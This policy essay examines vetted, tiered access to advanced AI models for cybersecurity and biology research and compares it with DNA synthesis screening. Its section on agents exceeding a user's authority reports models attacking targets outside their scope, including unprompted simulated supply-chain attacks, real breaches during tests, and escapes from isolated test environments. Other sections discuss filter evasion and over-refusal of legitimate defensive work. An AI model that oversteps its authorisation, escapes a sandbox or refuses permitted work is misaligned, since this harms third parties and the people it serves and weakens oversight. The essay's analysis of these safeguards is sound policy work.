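There is some reason to keep the tests secret. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that developers might "game" benchmarks to escape regulation, which is easier if they know the questions. But this does not justify hiding the criteria for customers, because publishing a requirement that partners operate critical infrastructure and protect their logins would not help a developer cheat on a test.

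Calling the scheme voluntary also makes a refusal harder to challenge, because the government can deny having made a decision. If a regional hospital had asked for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and been refused, OpenAI could have referred the hospital to the government, and the White House could have replied that companies decide who gets their models.

Foreign organisations have a further disadvantage, because they cannot vote for the officials who decide and cannot easily lobby them. Like Reinsch, the RUSI commentary warned that these organisations would look elsewhere, and it pointed to open-weight models from China. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. If many countries build on Chinese models, the US government will have less control over the models they use.

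Developers are also in a weak position when each negotiates alone. A company that the Pentagon has labelled a supply-chain risk, as it did Anthropic, has little leverage to refuse a request. Its competitors may agree to the request because good relations with the government can lead to contracts. A shared, published standard would let a developer object that a request went beyond what others had accepted. The Center for American Progress adds that a president could use secret approval to favour one company or political party over another, though it gives no example of this happening.

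### Published powers in the European Union

The RUSI commentary contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, a public law. Article 91 lets the EU request information and documents from developers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate those models, require access to them and appoint independent experts to help. A developer can compare a request with the law and object if it exceeds what the law allows.

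These articles are a fair comparison for the testing part of the US order, but they grant powers to inspect a model, not to choose its customers. They show that a government can examine advanced models under published rules, but not whether it could approve customers the same way. Published rules also leave some disputes unsettled. The EU's code of practice doesn't define the "appropriate access" it says outside evaluators should have, and developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is also their regulator.

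### The case for government approval

A government may know things about an applicant that a developer cannot find out. For example, the NSA could learn that a foreign intelligence service is already inside a company's network, so giving that company a powerful model might also give it to the intruders. Officials can also use early access to protect government systems before attackers have a similar model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that a senior official gave this as the reason for testing models before Britain did.

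This argument supports warnings about particular applicants better than it supports approval of every customer. An agency could tell a developer not to admit a certain company without deciding on the others. The agency might be unable to explain the warning publicly, but a judge or inspector with security clearance could check it.

The other argument is about who has the right to decide. Glasswing's critics had objected to a private company making such choices. Voters can remove a president, unlike Anthropic's executives, and Congress can question his officials. Some of the critics of the June approvals accept part of this argument. Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, and the Center for American Progress thinks the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily.

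Elected officials have a better claim than executives to decide who gets access only if voters and Congress can find out what they decided. Secret criteria and an unpublished partner list remove much of that advantage. Like Anthropic, the government also has its own interests, so its decisions need outside checks too. It is a customer and competes with others for limited computing power, as its reported objection to the 70 companies showed.

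The critics would keep a role for government but add such checks. The RUSI commentary recommends publishing now what triggers a review and what a trusted partner must show, and setting formal standards later. It also asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period the parties could agree on. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure of any restriction on a model and to let courts review it. Neither proposal would require the government to publish its classified tests or its intelligence about individual applicants.

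## Vetted security professionals at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most people who defend computer systems do not work for an organisation that a developer or government has selected as a partner. Many of them can apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetted-access programmes by proving who they are and describing their work. Approved applicants get answers that the companies' filters withhold from the general public. For example, a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission to find weak points, might have a request blocked before approval and the same request answered afterwards.

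These programmes combine the two kinds of control, because a person's verified status determines how strictly the company filters the model's outputs to them. A mistake in verification therefore leads to the wrong level of filtering. The company removes much of the filtering for any impostor it admits, while a genuine defender it rejects still faces the filters meant for unverified users.

### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

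OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It strengthened the safeguards for all users while starting a trial that let defenders get past some of them. Individuals went through an automated identity check, while a small number of organisations worked with the company directly and got more permissive models. OpenAI later added more tiers and gave customers in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work.

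In May the programme had three levels. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard filters. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, which was enough for most defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. A smaller group could try GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing if they accepted stronger verification and closer control of their accounts.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request to write a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. It classed this as a defensive task, since testing a patch can require a working exploit. In OpenAI's example, a user under the standard filters may get a notice that the chat was flagged, with a link to the vetting programme. Or the model may decline to write the exploit and offer something safer, such as a scanner that checks which version of the software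 is installed. The scanner would show whether the patch had been installed, but not whether it worked.

Verified users were still barred from stealing credentials, deploying malware, hiding inside a system and exploiting other people's systems without authorisation, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. The last ban is hard to enforce with a filter because the text of a request rarely proves who owns the target. From 1 June, OpenAI also required phishing-resistant logins, which a fake website cannot capture and reuse. This addressed the risk that an attacker would bypass vetting by stealing an approved user's account.

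By November the programme had become part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity offering, and Daybreak's join button opened the Trusted Access application form. Daybreak has a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier for offensive testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI counts thousands of security professionals among Daybreak's participants.

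Blue and Red access differ greatly in what they allow. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, even with Blue access, refused every task on RemoteExploitBench, a set of exploitation tasks. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected Red customers on 5 November, completed 95 per cent and failed one task, which suggests that there were about 20. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra with further training, so some of the gap could reflect greater skill, but Astra would have scored zero at any skill level because it refused every task.

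According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The benchmark supports the claim that the limits hinder defenders, since a Blue user who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable may get no help from Astra. It doesn't show whether attackers' models could have done the same tasks.

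### What the Red tier unlocks

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla had recently tested another advanced model, Mythos Preview, on the same code and fixed 271 flaws. In the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and produced working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system.

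Accounts differ on whether all the flaws had been patched. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says that the owners had patched every one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says only that Mozilla had released fixes for many of the Firefox flaws, and ETV Bharat says that some of the other fixes were still in progress. It is more likely that some flaws were still unpatched, given how slowly maintainers patched the ones that Anthropic reported to them.

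Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, ran an exercise that makes the clearest case for restricting such a model. Dragos put a Daybreak Red model on a mock power plant and gave the model almost no information. The model distinguished the industrial equipment from the ordinary computers and found two unknown flaws in software that manages protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. OpenAI refined its safeguards after the tests. It rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level it had first given to Astra. It rated the previous cyber model High, one level lower.

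OpenAI says it plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers. Until then, testers who pass the checks for Red are eligible for the model, but OpenAI selects which eligible customers get it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The Cyber Verification Program originally had one level, which reduced the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models for vetted defenders. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged it with Project Glasswing and divided the combined program into three tiers. All three include the Mythos models, which Anthropic had previously reserved for selected organisations. The rules below are from the December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

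| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
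| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are running late | None |

Anthropic intends Defense Access to be broad. NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish republication of part of the October announcement, lists regional hospitals, municipal utilities, small security firms and open-source maintainers as eligible. Many of these had little chance of joining Glasswing, where a typical member's software could affect 100 million people.

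Red Team Access requires evidence that offensive testing is the applicant's real work. An established testing firm must provide one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. A company's internal team must document the company's security programme and the team's skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

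Prior approval is much better evidence of legitimate use than nationality or the size of an employer. But the applicant confirms it once, for all future tests, and Anthropic doesn't inspect each contract. A dishonest tester with real certificates could satisfy most of the requirements.

Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test systems such as flight operating systems or interbank transfer networks, and describe what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Unlike new applicants, Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used.

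Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Help Net Security reports that filters in the Red Team tier also block deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems. Approval changes only the cyber filters, so a vetted penetration tester who asks about virology meets the same biology filters as any other user.

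Approval initially covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients must apply again for each service it sells, and clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. This prevents an approved firm from giving unvetted customers access to the model. Small organisations that hire outsiders to test their systems therefore depend on those outsiders getting both approvals.

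### Testing the tiers

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under each tier's filters using CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times per tier, for a total of 50 trials per tier.

| Filters | Trials with a block | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
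| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

The model scored 68 per cent in the Red Team tier and 67.6 per cent with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The tier's filters therefore had almost no effect on the score in this benchmark. This was intended, because the tier exists for authorised attacks, but it means that protection against misuse of these abilities comes from checking applicants and monitoring their accounts.

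The four successes in 50 trials under Defense Access look like cases where the filters were too loose, since the tier doesn't cover whole attack operations. But some steps in an attack, such as confirming that a vulnerability is real, are also permitted defensive work, so a filter that stopped all 50 trials would probably have blocked more defensive work too. With only 50 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 19 per cent.

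The test measured how often the filters interrupted attacks, but not how often they made the second error, such as interrupting a malware analyst with Defense Access. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be refused help with work their tier allows, but its rules don't include a refusal rate.

### An invented example: impostors and public attackers

In Anthropic's test, the model succeeded in 68 per cent of trials with Red Team filters and none with public ones. This seems to imply that impostors are a much greater danger than malicious members of the public, though there may be far more attackers among the public. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 impostors hold Red Team Access and 10,000 malicious people use the public model, and that each makes one attempt at the success rate found in the test.

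| Group | Attackers (invented) | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors with Red Team Access | 100 | 68 per cent | 68 |
| Public users, as observed | 10,000 | 0 per cent | 0 |
| Public users, upper limit | 10,000 | About 6 per cent | About 600 |

The upper limit is necessary because the true success rate can be above zero even when all 50 trials fail. If the true rate is p, the chance that one trial fails is 1 − p, and the chance that 50 independent trials all fail is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Statisticians conventionally set the upper limit at the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.058, or just under 6 per cent. The "rule of three" approximates the limit by dividing three by the number of trials, which gives 6 per cent.

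The test is therefore compatible with anything from no successful attacks by the public to about 600, which is nearly nine times as many as the impostors achieve. The two groups would do equal damage if the public success rate were 0.68 per cent. Anthropic would have needed about 440 independent trials without a success to rule out a rate that high with the same confidence.

Even the 6 per cent limit is too optimistic, because the 50 trials were not independent. Anthropic ran each of ten challenges five times. If the filter blocks a challenge's opening prompt once, it will probably block the same prompt the next four times, so the repeats add little information. In the worst case, there were effectively only ten observations, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 26 per cent, or 2,600 successful attacks by the public.

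A more serious weakness is that the published results cover only the benchmark's own tasks. They don't include attempts by people trying to evade the filter, such as the UK AI Security Institute experts who got past Fable 5's filters on single questions. A bound calculated from ordinary prompts doesn't apply to such people's success rate, however many ordinary prompts the tester adds.

Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would succeed about 9.5 per cent of the time. Repetition also helps impostors, who start from a much higher success rate. But Anthropic knows which organisation an impostor applied through and can close its access, whereas a person banned from a public account may be able to open another.

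Vetting has to keep the number of impostors small, and the user limits affect how much harm a single mistake can do. One fraudulent firm with Red Team Access could supply 75 of the 100 impostors in the example. Defense Access has no default limit on users, but most of its blocks on attacks remain in place.

### Identity documents and stored conversations

An individual who applies to Anthropic needs physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must attest that it carries out background checks, uses devices it controls and limits outgoing network connections. These requirements make stolen or borrowed access less useful, but a small firm may have to buy equipment and change how it works before it can apply.

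Verification is a greater burden on some people than others, and it can keep out people who have nothing illegal to hide. A bug bounty hunter who publishes under a pseudonym must give Anthropic their real name. A maintainer in a repressive country may have good reason not to connect their passport to a record of the flaws they investigate.

Anthropic requires data retention in the programme so that it can detect misuse, and by default human reviewers may read conversations that its automated systems flag. Those conversations can reveal unrepaired flaws in a security team's own products, which would be valuable to anyone who stole the data. Monitoring is still hard to give up because the Red Team filters block so little. If a company neither blocked attacks nor kept records of them, it would have to rely entirely on having approved the right people.

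As an exception, organisations that Anthropic has already exempted from retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally with no retention. The published rules give independent researchers no comparable option, even though these researchers are limited to the tier with the most blocks. Retention therefore depends more on a customer's arrangements with Anthropic than on how dangerous the customer's access is.

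OpenAI has introduced more frequent checks when a request to GPT-6 Cyber involves high-risk behaviour, and it monitors for actions outside the user's authorisation. It told customers they could still opt out of having their Daybreak usage train its models, The Vanguard USA reports. Opting out of training does not by itself rule out monitoring, since a provider can examine a conversation for misuse without training on it.

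### Individuals who cannot reach the higher tiers

At Anthropic, individuals can apply only for Defense Access, however experienced they are. For example, a freelance penetration tester with ten years' experience cannot apply for Red Team Access in her own name. If she registers a company, the company may qualify if it meets the security requirements and has a recent credit in its own name for finding a flaw.

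Anthropic has reasons to prefer organisations. A company has a registration that outsiders can check, employees who may notice a colleague's misconduct, and a reputation with its clients. It can also separate the people who apply for access from those who use it. None of this proves good intentions, and a criminal group can register a company too, but it gives Anthropic more ways to verify the applicant and more people to contact if something goes wrong.

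The restriction hinders work that individuals often do well. Open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can use Defense Access to analyse and confirm a vulnerability, but they can't get the tier meant for developing exploits. Maintainers sometimes need an exploit to persuade others that a flaw is serious.

Organisations can fail vetting for reasons unrelated to their competence. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the legal environment an applicant operates in and the risk that somebody could divert the model's abilities or compel the applicant to provide access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A company that reapplies with better certificates may still fail because of its country's laws.

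### Losing access after approval

Anthropic's December rules allow it to review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The October version reserved the power to withdraw access but did not state this condition, so the later wording is slightly more informative for users. Anthropic still decides whether a violation occurred.

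An approved security firm could easily lose access by mistake, because its penetration test and an attack by an intruder using its login can produce the same series of requests. An automated system that reacts quickly will limit the damage from an intruder, but it may also stop a legitimate test halfway through. The tester then has to prove that the activity was authorised, perhaps with a contract that the client wants kept confidential.

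The rules don't describe an appeal process. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, and Anthropic recommends this when the applicant has stronger evidence. Reapplying helps someone who chose the wrong account or forgot a document, but it is less useful to someone whose access Anthropic withdrew by mistake, because that person needs to know what the company thinks happened. Anthropic promises to email applicants a decision, but it doesn't promise to give reasons.

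Approved users can also lose access through an administrative mistake. Organisations that use the models through Anthropic's developer console must keep their approved users within the tier's limit, and every administrator counts towards it. If a company with 75 Red Team users appoints one more administrator, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls again. This prevents companies from exceeding the limit, but it also cuts off 75 people who are still individually eligible.

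Such interruptions matter more in security than in most work because a defender who loses the model during a break-in may need it back that night. The quickest review has a two-day target, and the published rules set no faster one for restoring access. Applicants for the higher tiers can use a lower tier while they wait. A similar arrangement for disputed removals would leave a tester with some defensive tools during the investigation.

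### When an agent exceeds its user's authority

Vetting assumes that the approved person decides what the model does. This is largely true when a model answers single questions. An agent chooses its own actions over many steps, so it can do things its user never requested. Suppose a bank authorises a tester to attack one of its servers, and the agent finds that a supplier's machine would be an easier way in. The agent may attack the supplier, which never gave permission, even if the tester's identity, certificates and contract are all genuine.

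OpenAI measured this with a honeypot, a decoy service that the agent could exploit but that was outside its authorised scope. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exploited the decoy in 0.07 per cent of tests, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With the safety instructions OpenAI recommends for deployment, GPT-6 Cyber never exploited it.

That is a large improvement, but if customers ran 100,000 jobs under similar conditions without the instructions, a failure rate of 0.07 per cent would still produce about 70 attacks on unauthorised targets. The perfect result with instructions, like the zero in Anthropic's test, does not rule out a small failure rate. A success rate of 99.93 per cent requires at least about 1,300 tests. If OpenAI ran about that many with the instructions too, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent.

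In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation based on the incident, which should make a repeat less likely. It is less certain how the model would behave when it has an incentive to attack a target very different from those in its training.

An independent test of GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, gave a worse result. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in September, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, without being asked to. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder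 tampers with software that other organisations will install. The attacks were simulated, so no real organisation was harmed.

The two sets of results do not contradict each other. GPT-6 Cyber had further training in staying within scope, and testing a model with a single decoy is different from testing it with a whole supply chain. OpenAI also designed and reported its own test, while the institute works for the British government. The institute's figure is not a failure rate for approved Daybreak customers, who use a different model with some safeguards still active.

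The institute's test is still relevant to vetted access because the classifiers were switched off. These programmes loosen cyber filters because the company trusts the user, but the same filters might also have stopped an agent from attacking a third party on its own initiative. When a company removes them for a trustworthy tester, it removes that protection too, even though the background check didn't assess how the agent would behave.

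OpenAI was running the July evaluation itself, so nobody had deceived it about who was using the models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic reviewed the incidents with Irregular, a security company that was also conducting its own investigation. Stricter checks on users would not have prevented any of these breaches.

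Other controls act on the agent directly. OpenAI recommends running GPT-6 Cyber in a sandbox (an isolated environment), reviewing its actions and having people oversee high-risk work. In the bank example, a sandbox that can reach only the authorised server protects the supplier even if the agent tries to attack it. But in controlled tests, OpenAI's researchers have used GPT-6 Cyber with other models to escape isolated environments, so the sandbox needs testing against the model that will run in it.

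Anthropic requires outbound network controls for Red Team and Specialized Access, where agents are most likely to carry out attacks. It does not require them for Defense Access, although four of that tier's 50 test trials ended in a successful operation. Requiring approval before an agent contacts any system not on the tester's list would slow some work. But it would check each action against the client's permission instead of relying on a check of the tester's identity months earlier.

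## Biology: checking the request and checking the person

Suppliers of synthetic DNA were checking both requests and customers long before AI companies were. A biologist who needs a gene can send a supplier its sequence, the order of its chemical letters, and receive the DNA by post. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which showed that the same service could help somebody make a dangerous virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces what followed, including the screening software that private organisations developed in the mid-2000s for suppliers to use voluntarily.

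### How suppliers screen an order

To check the request, a supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. US officials call the sequences they worry about "sequences of concern". These include sequences that could cause harm if someone put them into a different organism, according to the notice of the health department's guidance in the Federal Register (2023). The guidance applies equally to RNA and DNA, because laboratories can convert one into the other.

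To check the person, the supplier confirms the customer's identity and considers whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. For example, a vaccine company has an obvious use for a gene from a virus it makes vaccines against.

Neither check is enough alone. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* gives the example of a researcher who wants to make one protein from the smallpox virus. The sequence is public, and an attacker would order the same one, so the supplier cannot tell from a match which of them placed the order. But a supplier that checked only customers would fill any order that appeared to come from someone with a reputable employer, including one placed by a thief using a real scientist's account.

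The sequence check can also miss something dangerous that doesn't resemble anything in the database. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in *Science* in which researchers used AI to redesign proteins and found, in computer tests, that some of the new sequences got past the screening software. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. A more lasting solution would be to judge a sequence by what it does rather than by what it resembles. A US standard of this kind was due to take effect in October 2026, but shortly before then, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) pointed out that the government had still not published the guidance suppliers needed to apply it.

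When the software flags an order, somebody at the supplier looks into it and may ask the customer what the DNA is for, or ask the customer's institution to confirm the project. The supplier then fulfils, delays or rejects the order. A virologist with an unusual but legitimate order therefore gets a chance to explain it before a person decides, which Fable 5's biology filters did not give users.

### The American and British rules

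On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national screening policy, which replaced a framework from 2024. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an explainer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit organisation, sets out what it requires. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must:

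- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Apart from limited offline use, these must not run any job that verified software has not authorised. Suppliers must report concerns they cannot resolve, and the screening software's operators will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A virologist's order may therefore be reported even if the supplier is satisfied with the explanation.

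Institutions have strong reasons to comply, because a violation can immediately end their funding and bar them from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

In October 2024, the British government published legally non-binding guidance that asked suppliers to check both sequences and customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also finds similar initiatives in the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, since foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American requirements.

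The US policy has several gaps. Privately funded laboratories can still buy from suppliers that don't screen orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays experts' comments to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but warned that someone could split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, although many older ones are in use, and that people can modify a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. NIST also has a lot of work to do in a short time, without guaranteed funding.

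Two bipartisan bills would extend screening to the private market. One of them, S. 3741, would require suppliers to detect orders split among several companies without revealing customers' private data to each other, according to Congress Docket's summary. An open letter of June 2026, reprinted in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, argues that keeping records could let investigators trace a threat to its source even if no single sequence had looked suspicious. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

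AI executives have self-interested reasons to support such rules, too. Screening DNA orders catches some of the dangerous designs that their own filters miss, because a design is harmless until somebody makes it. It also places most of the cost on DNA suppliers. But a customer rejected by an American supplier can try one in another country, and ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34 per cent of the world's suppliers.

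### Wybitul's proposal for AI models

Wybitul's 2025 framework would also have AI developers check both the request and the person. A developer would first sort its model's possible answers into risk categories, with help from experts. Broad topics are too crude for this. Work with a dangerous pathogen, for example, involves obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating specialised equipment. Experts would rate the knowledge needed for each task separately, according to how often people use it for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

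The developer would then decide what a user must show to receive answers in each category. Wybitul illustrates this with three levels:

| Risk | Example | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic biology | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Proof of identity |
| High | Features of viral surface proteins | A biosafety certificate |

Suppose someone asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. As the model answers, the system classifies the answer as high-risk and checks whether the user has registered a biosafety certificate. If they have, they get the answer; otherwise, the system refuses by default and explains which credential would give them access. When the classifier is unsure, the system could answer anyway but keep a more detailed record, or have the answer reviewed before the user sees it.

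Existing safeguard classifiers could be adapted to do the sorting. Wybitul also suggests storing sensitive knowledge in separate modules inside the model, which the model would have to activate to answer questions that need that knowledge. A jailbreak that avoided detection by keeping the virology module off would also leave the model without its virology knowledge. The module idea is entirely theoretical, and Wybitul did not build the wider system either.

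### Questions that look innocent separately

The question about surface proteins could be one piece of a harmful project that an attacker has split into ordinary immunology questions. A filter that checks only the text must either allow all of these questions or block them for immunologists too.

Under Wybitul's framework, an attacker gains little by splitting the project into separate questions, because each sensitive question requires the same certificate. The developer does not have to infer the project's goal from the questions. It also knows who asked them, so it can examine one person's questions together or help investigators afterwards.

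This works only if the pieces fall into restricted categories. Some harmful projects may depend on knowledge so basic that no developer could require a certificate for it without shutting out students, and Wybitul acknowledges that not every harmful use can be broken down neatly. An attacker could also put different questions to different companies' models, much as a buyer could split a DNA order among suppliers. The Senate bill tries to address this for DNA, but Wybitul proposes nothing comparable for AI.

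### How much inconvenience would it cause?

Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 per cent of queries. By comparison, he says existing classifiers wrongly refuse about 0.5 per cent. He considers the extra friction acceptable in this field, citing a virology test by Götting and colleagues as evidence that leading models have more practical knowledge than 94 per cent of expert virologists.

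The 0.85 per cent is an estimate from usage data, not a measurement of a working system. Wybitul took a public dataset of one million Claude conversations, which Anthropic had grouped by topic, and added up the topics whose descriptions contained certain words or parts of words. Some of these, such as "neuro" and "cell", match a lot of biology unrelated to pathogens. The list also omits words one might expect, such as "vaccine" and "toxin". The dataset covers only Claude's free and Pro plans, so it excludes companies that connect their own software to the model, including any drug developers that do so.

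Wybitul calls the figure an upper limit, since a real system would restrict fewer questions. This limit assumes the classifier recognises pathogen questions perfectly. If it also wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the remaining 99.15 per cent of queries, about 1.35 per cent of all queries would need verification.

Wybitul attributes the figure for wrong refusals to Sharma and colleagues, whose main result was slightly lower, a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues later reported a rate of 0.05 per cent for an improved design. The verification scheme would affect 17 times as many queries as this improved classifier refuses.

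But being asked for a credential is less inconvenient than being refused, because a user who can verify does so once and can then ask any number of questions in that category. The number of people affected might therefore be much smaller than the number of queries. Those people would mostly be biologists, though, so their burden would be higher than the average.

Wybitul also puts the cost of an identity check at under $2 per user, paid once, though the source he cites, the payment company Stripe, gives a price starting at $2. The difference hardly matters to a large company, but the figure covers only proof of identity, which in his example is enough to access CRISPR protocols. Users need a biosafety certificate to get an answer to the question about viral surface proteins, and he doesn't estimate the cost of obtaining or checking one.

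His argument is strongest for questions that a model already refuses. If a developer offers verification only for those, nobody loses any answers, and legitimate users gain a way to get more. This would have helped the biologists whose questions Fable 5 blocked. It is harder to justify requiring a certificate for questions that the model currently answers for everyone, because legitimate users would then have to prove who they are to get the same answers, in order to make an attack more difficult.

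### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

By the end of 2026 both companies were offering biologists less restricted models after checking who they were, as they did for security professionals. Their programmes mainly assess organisations and projects, whereas Wybitul's design requires a particular credential from each user who asks a sensitive question.

One of OpenAI's several programmes, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, covers the company's mainline models. An organisation must prove its identity, show that the applicant has authority to apply on its behalf, and describe a research purpose that fits its mission. It may then use the models only for the activities in its approved application, which can include vaccine development, public-health work and supervised teaching.

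OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Selected institutions with existing service agreements can apply through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* for more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks their requests for help with weapons.

OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, a model designed for life-science research. In tests with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the best of the model's ten attempts to predict how RNA sequences would function ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. This result overstates how well the model would do in practice, since a researcher would not always know which attempt was best. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions for access: legitimate research with clear public benefit,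 proper safety oversight, and a secure environment in which only approved people use the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related scheme for vetted developers and government partners working on defences against biological threats.

Anthropic took longer to open its strongest models to biologists. In August, according to *Expanding support for scientists*, the company still limited professional researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on a programme that would give them Mythos models. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can apply through the programme for that model's advanced capabilities.

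OpenAI does not disclose in its programme descriptions how many applicants it rejects, so outsiders cannot tell how many legitimate researchers it excludes. Under its terms for biology research, it can suspend access "in its sole discretion" without a refund, and the terms include no appeal process. It may ask for more documents before allowing access to continue, which at least gives the customer some chance to answer its concerns.

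### Specialised biological models

The problem extends beyond general chatbots to AI tools that researchers build to work directly with biological sequences and structures. Some can design new proteins or genomes. In August 2026, according to Hindustan Times, *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 functional viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria and could help treat disease, but the same kind of tool might one day help design something that infects people.

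NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes that developers rate each tool by risk and give the riskier ones only to users whose legitimacy they have checked. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) attributes the framework to Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello. Because the restriction applies to the whole tool, developers don't have to classify each answer, but it also blocks harmless uses by unapproved users.

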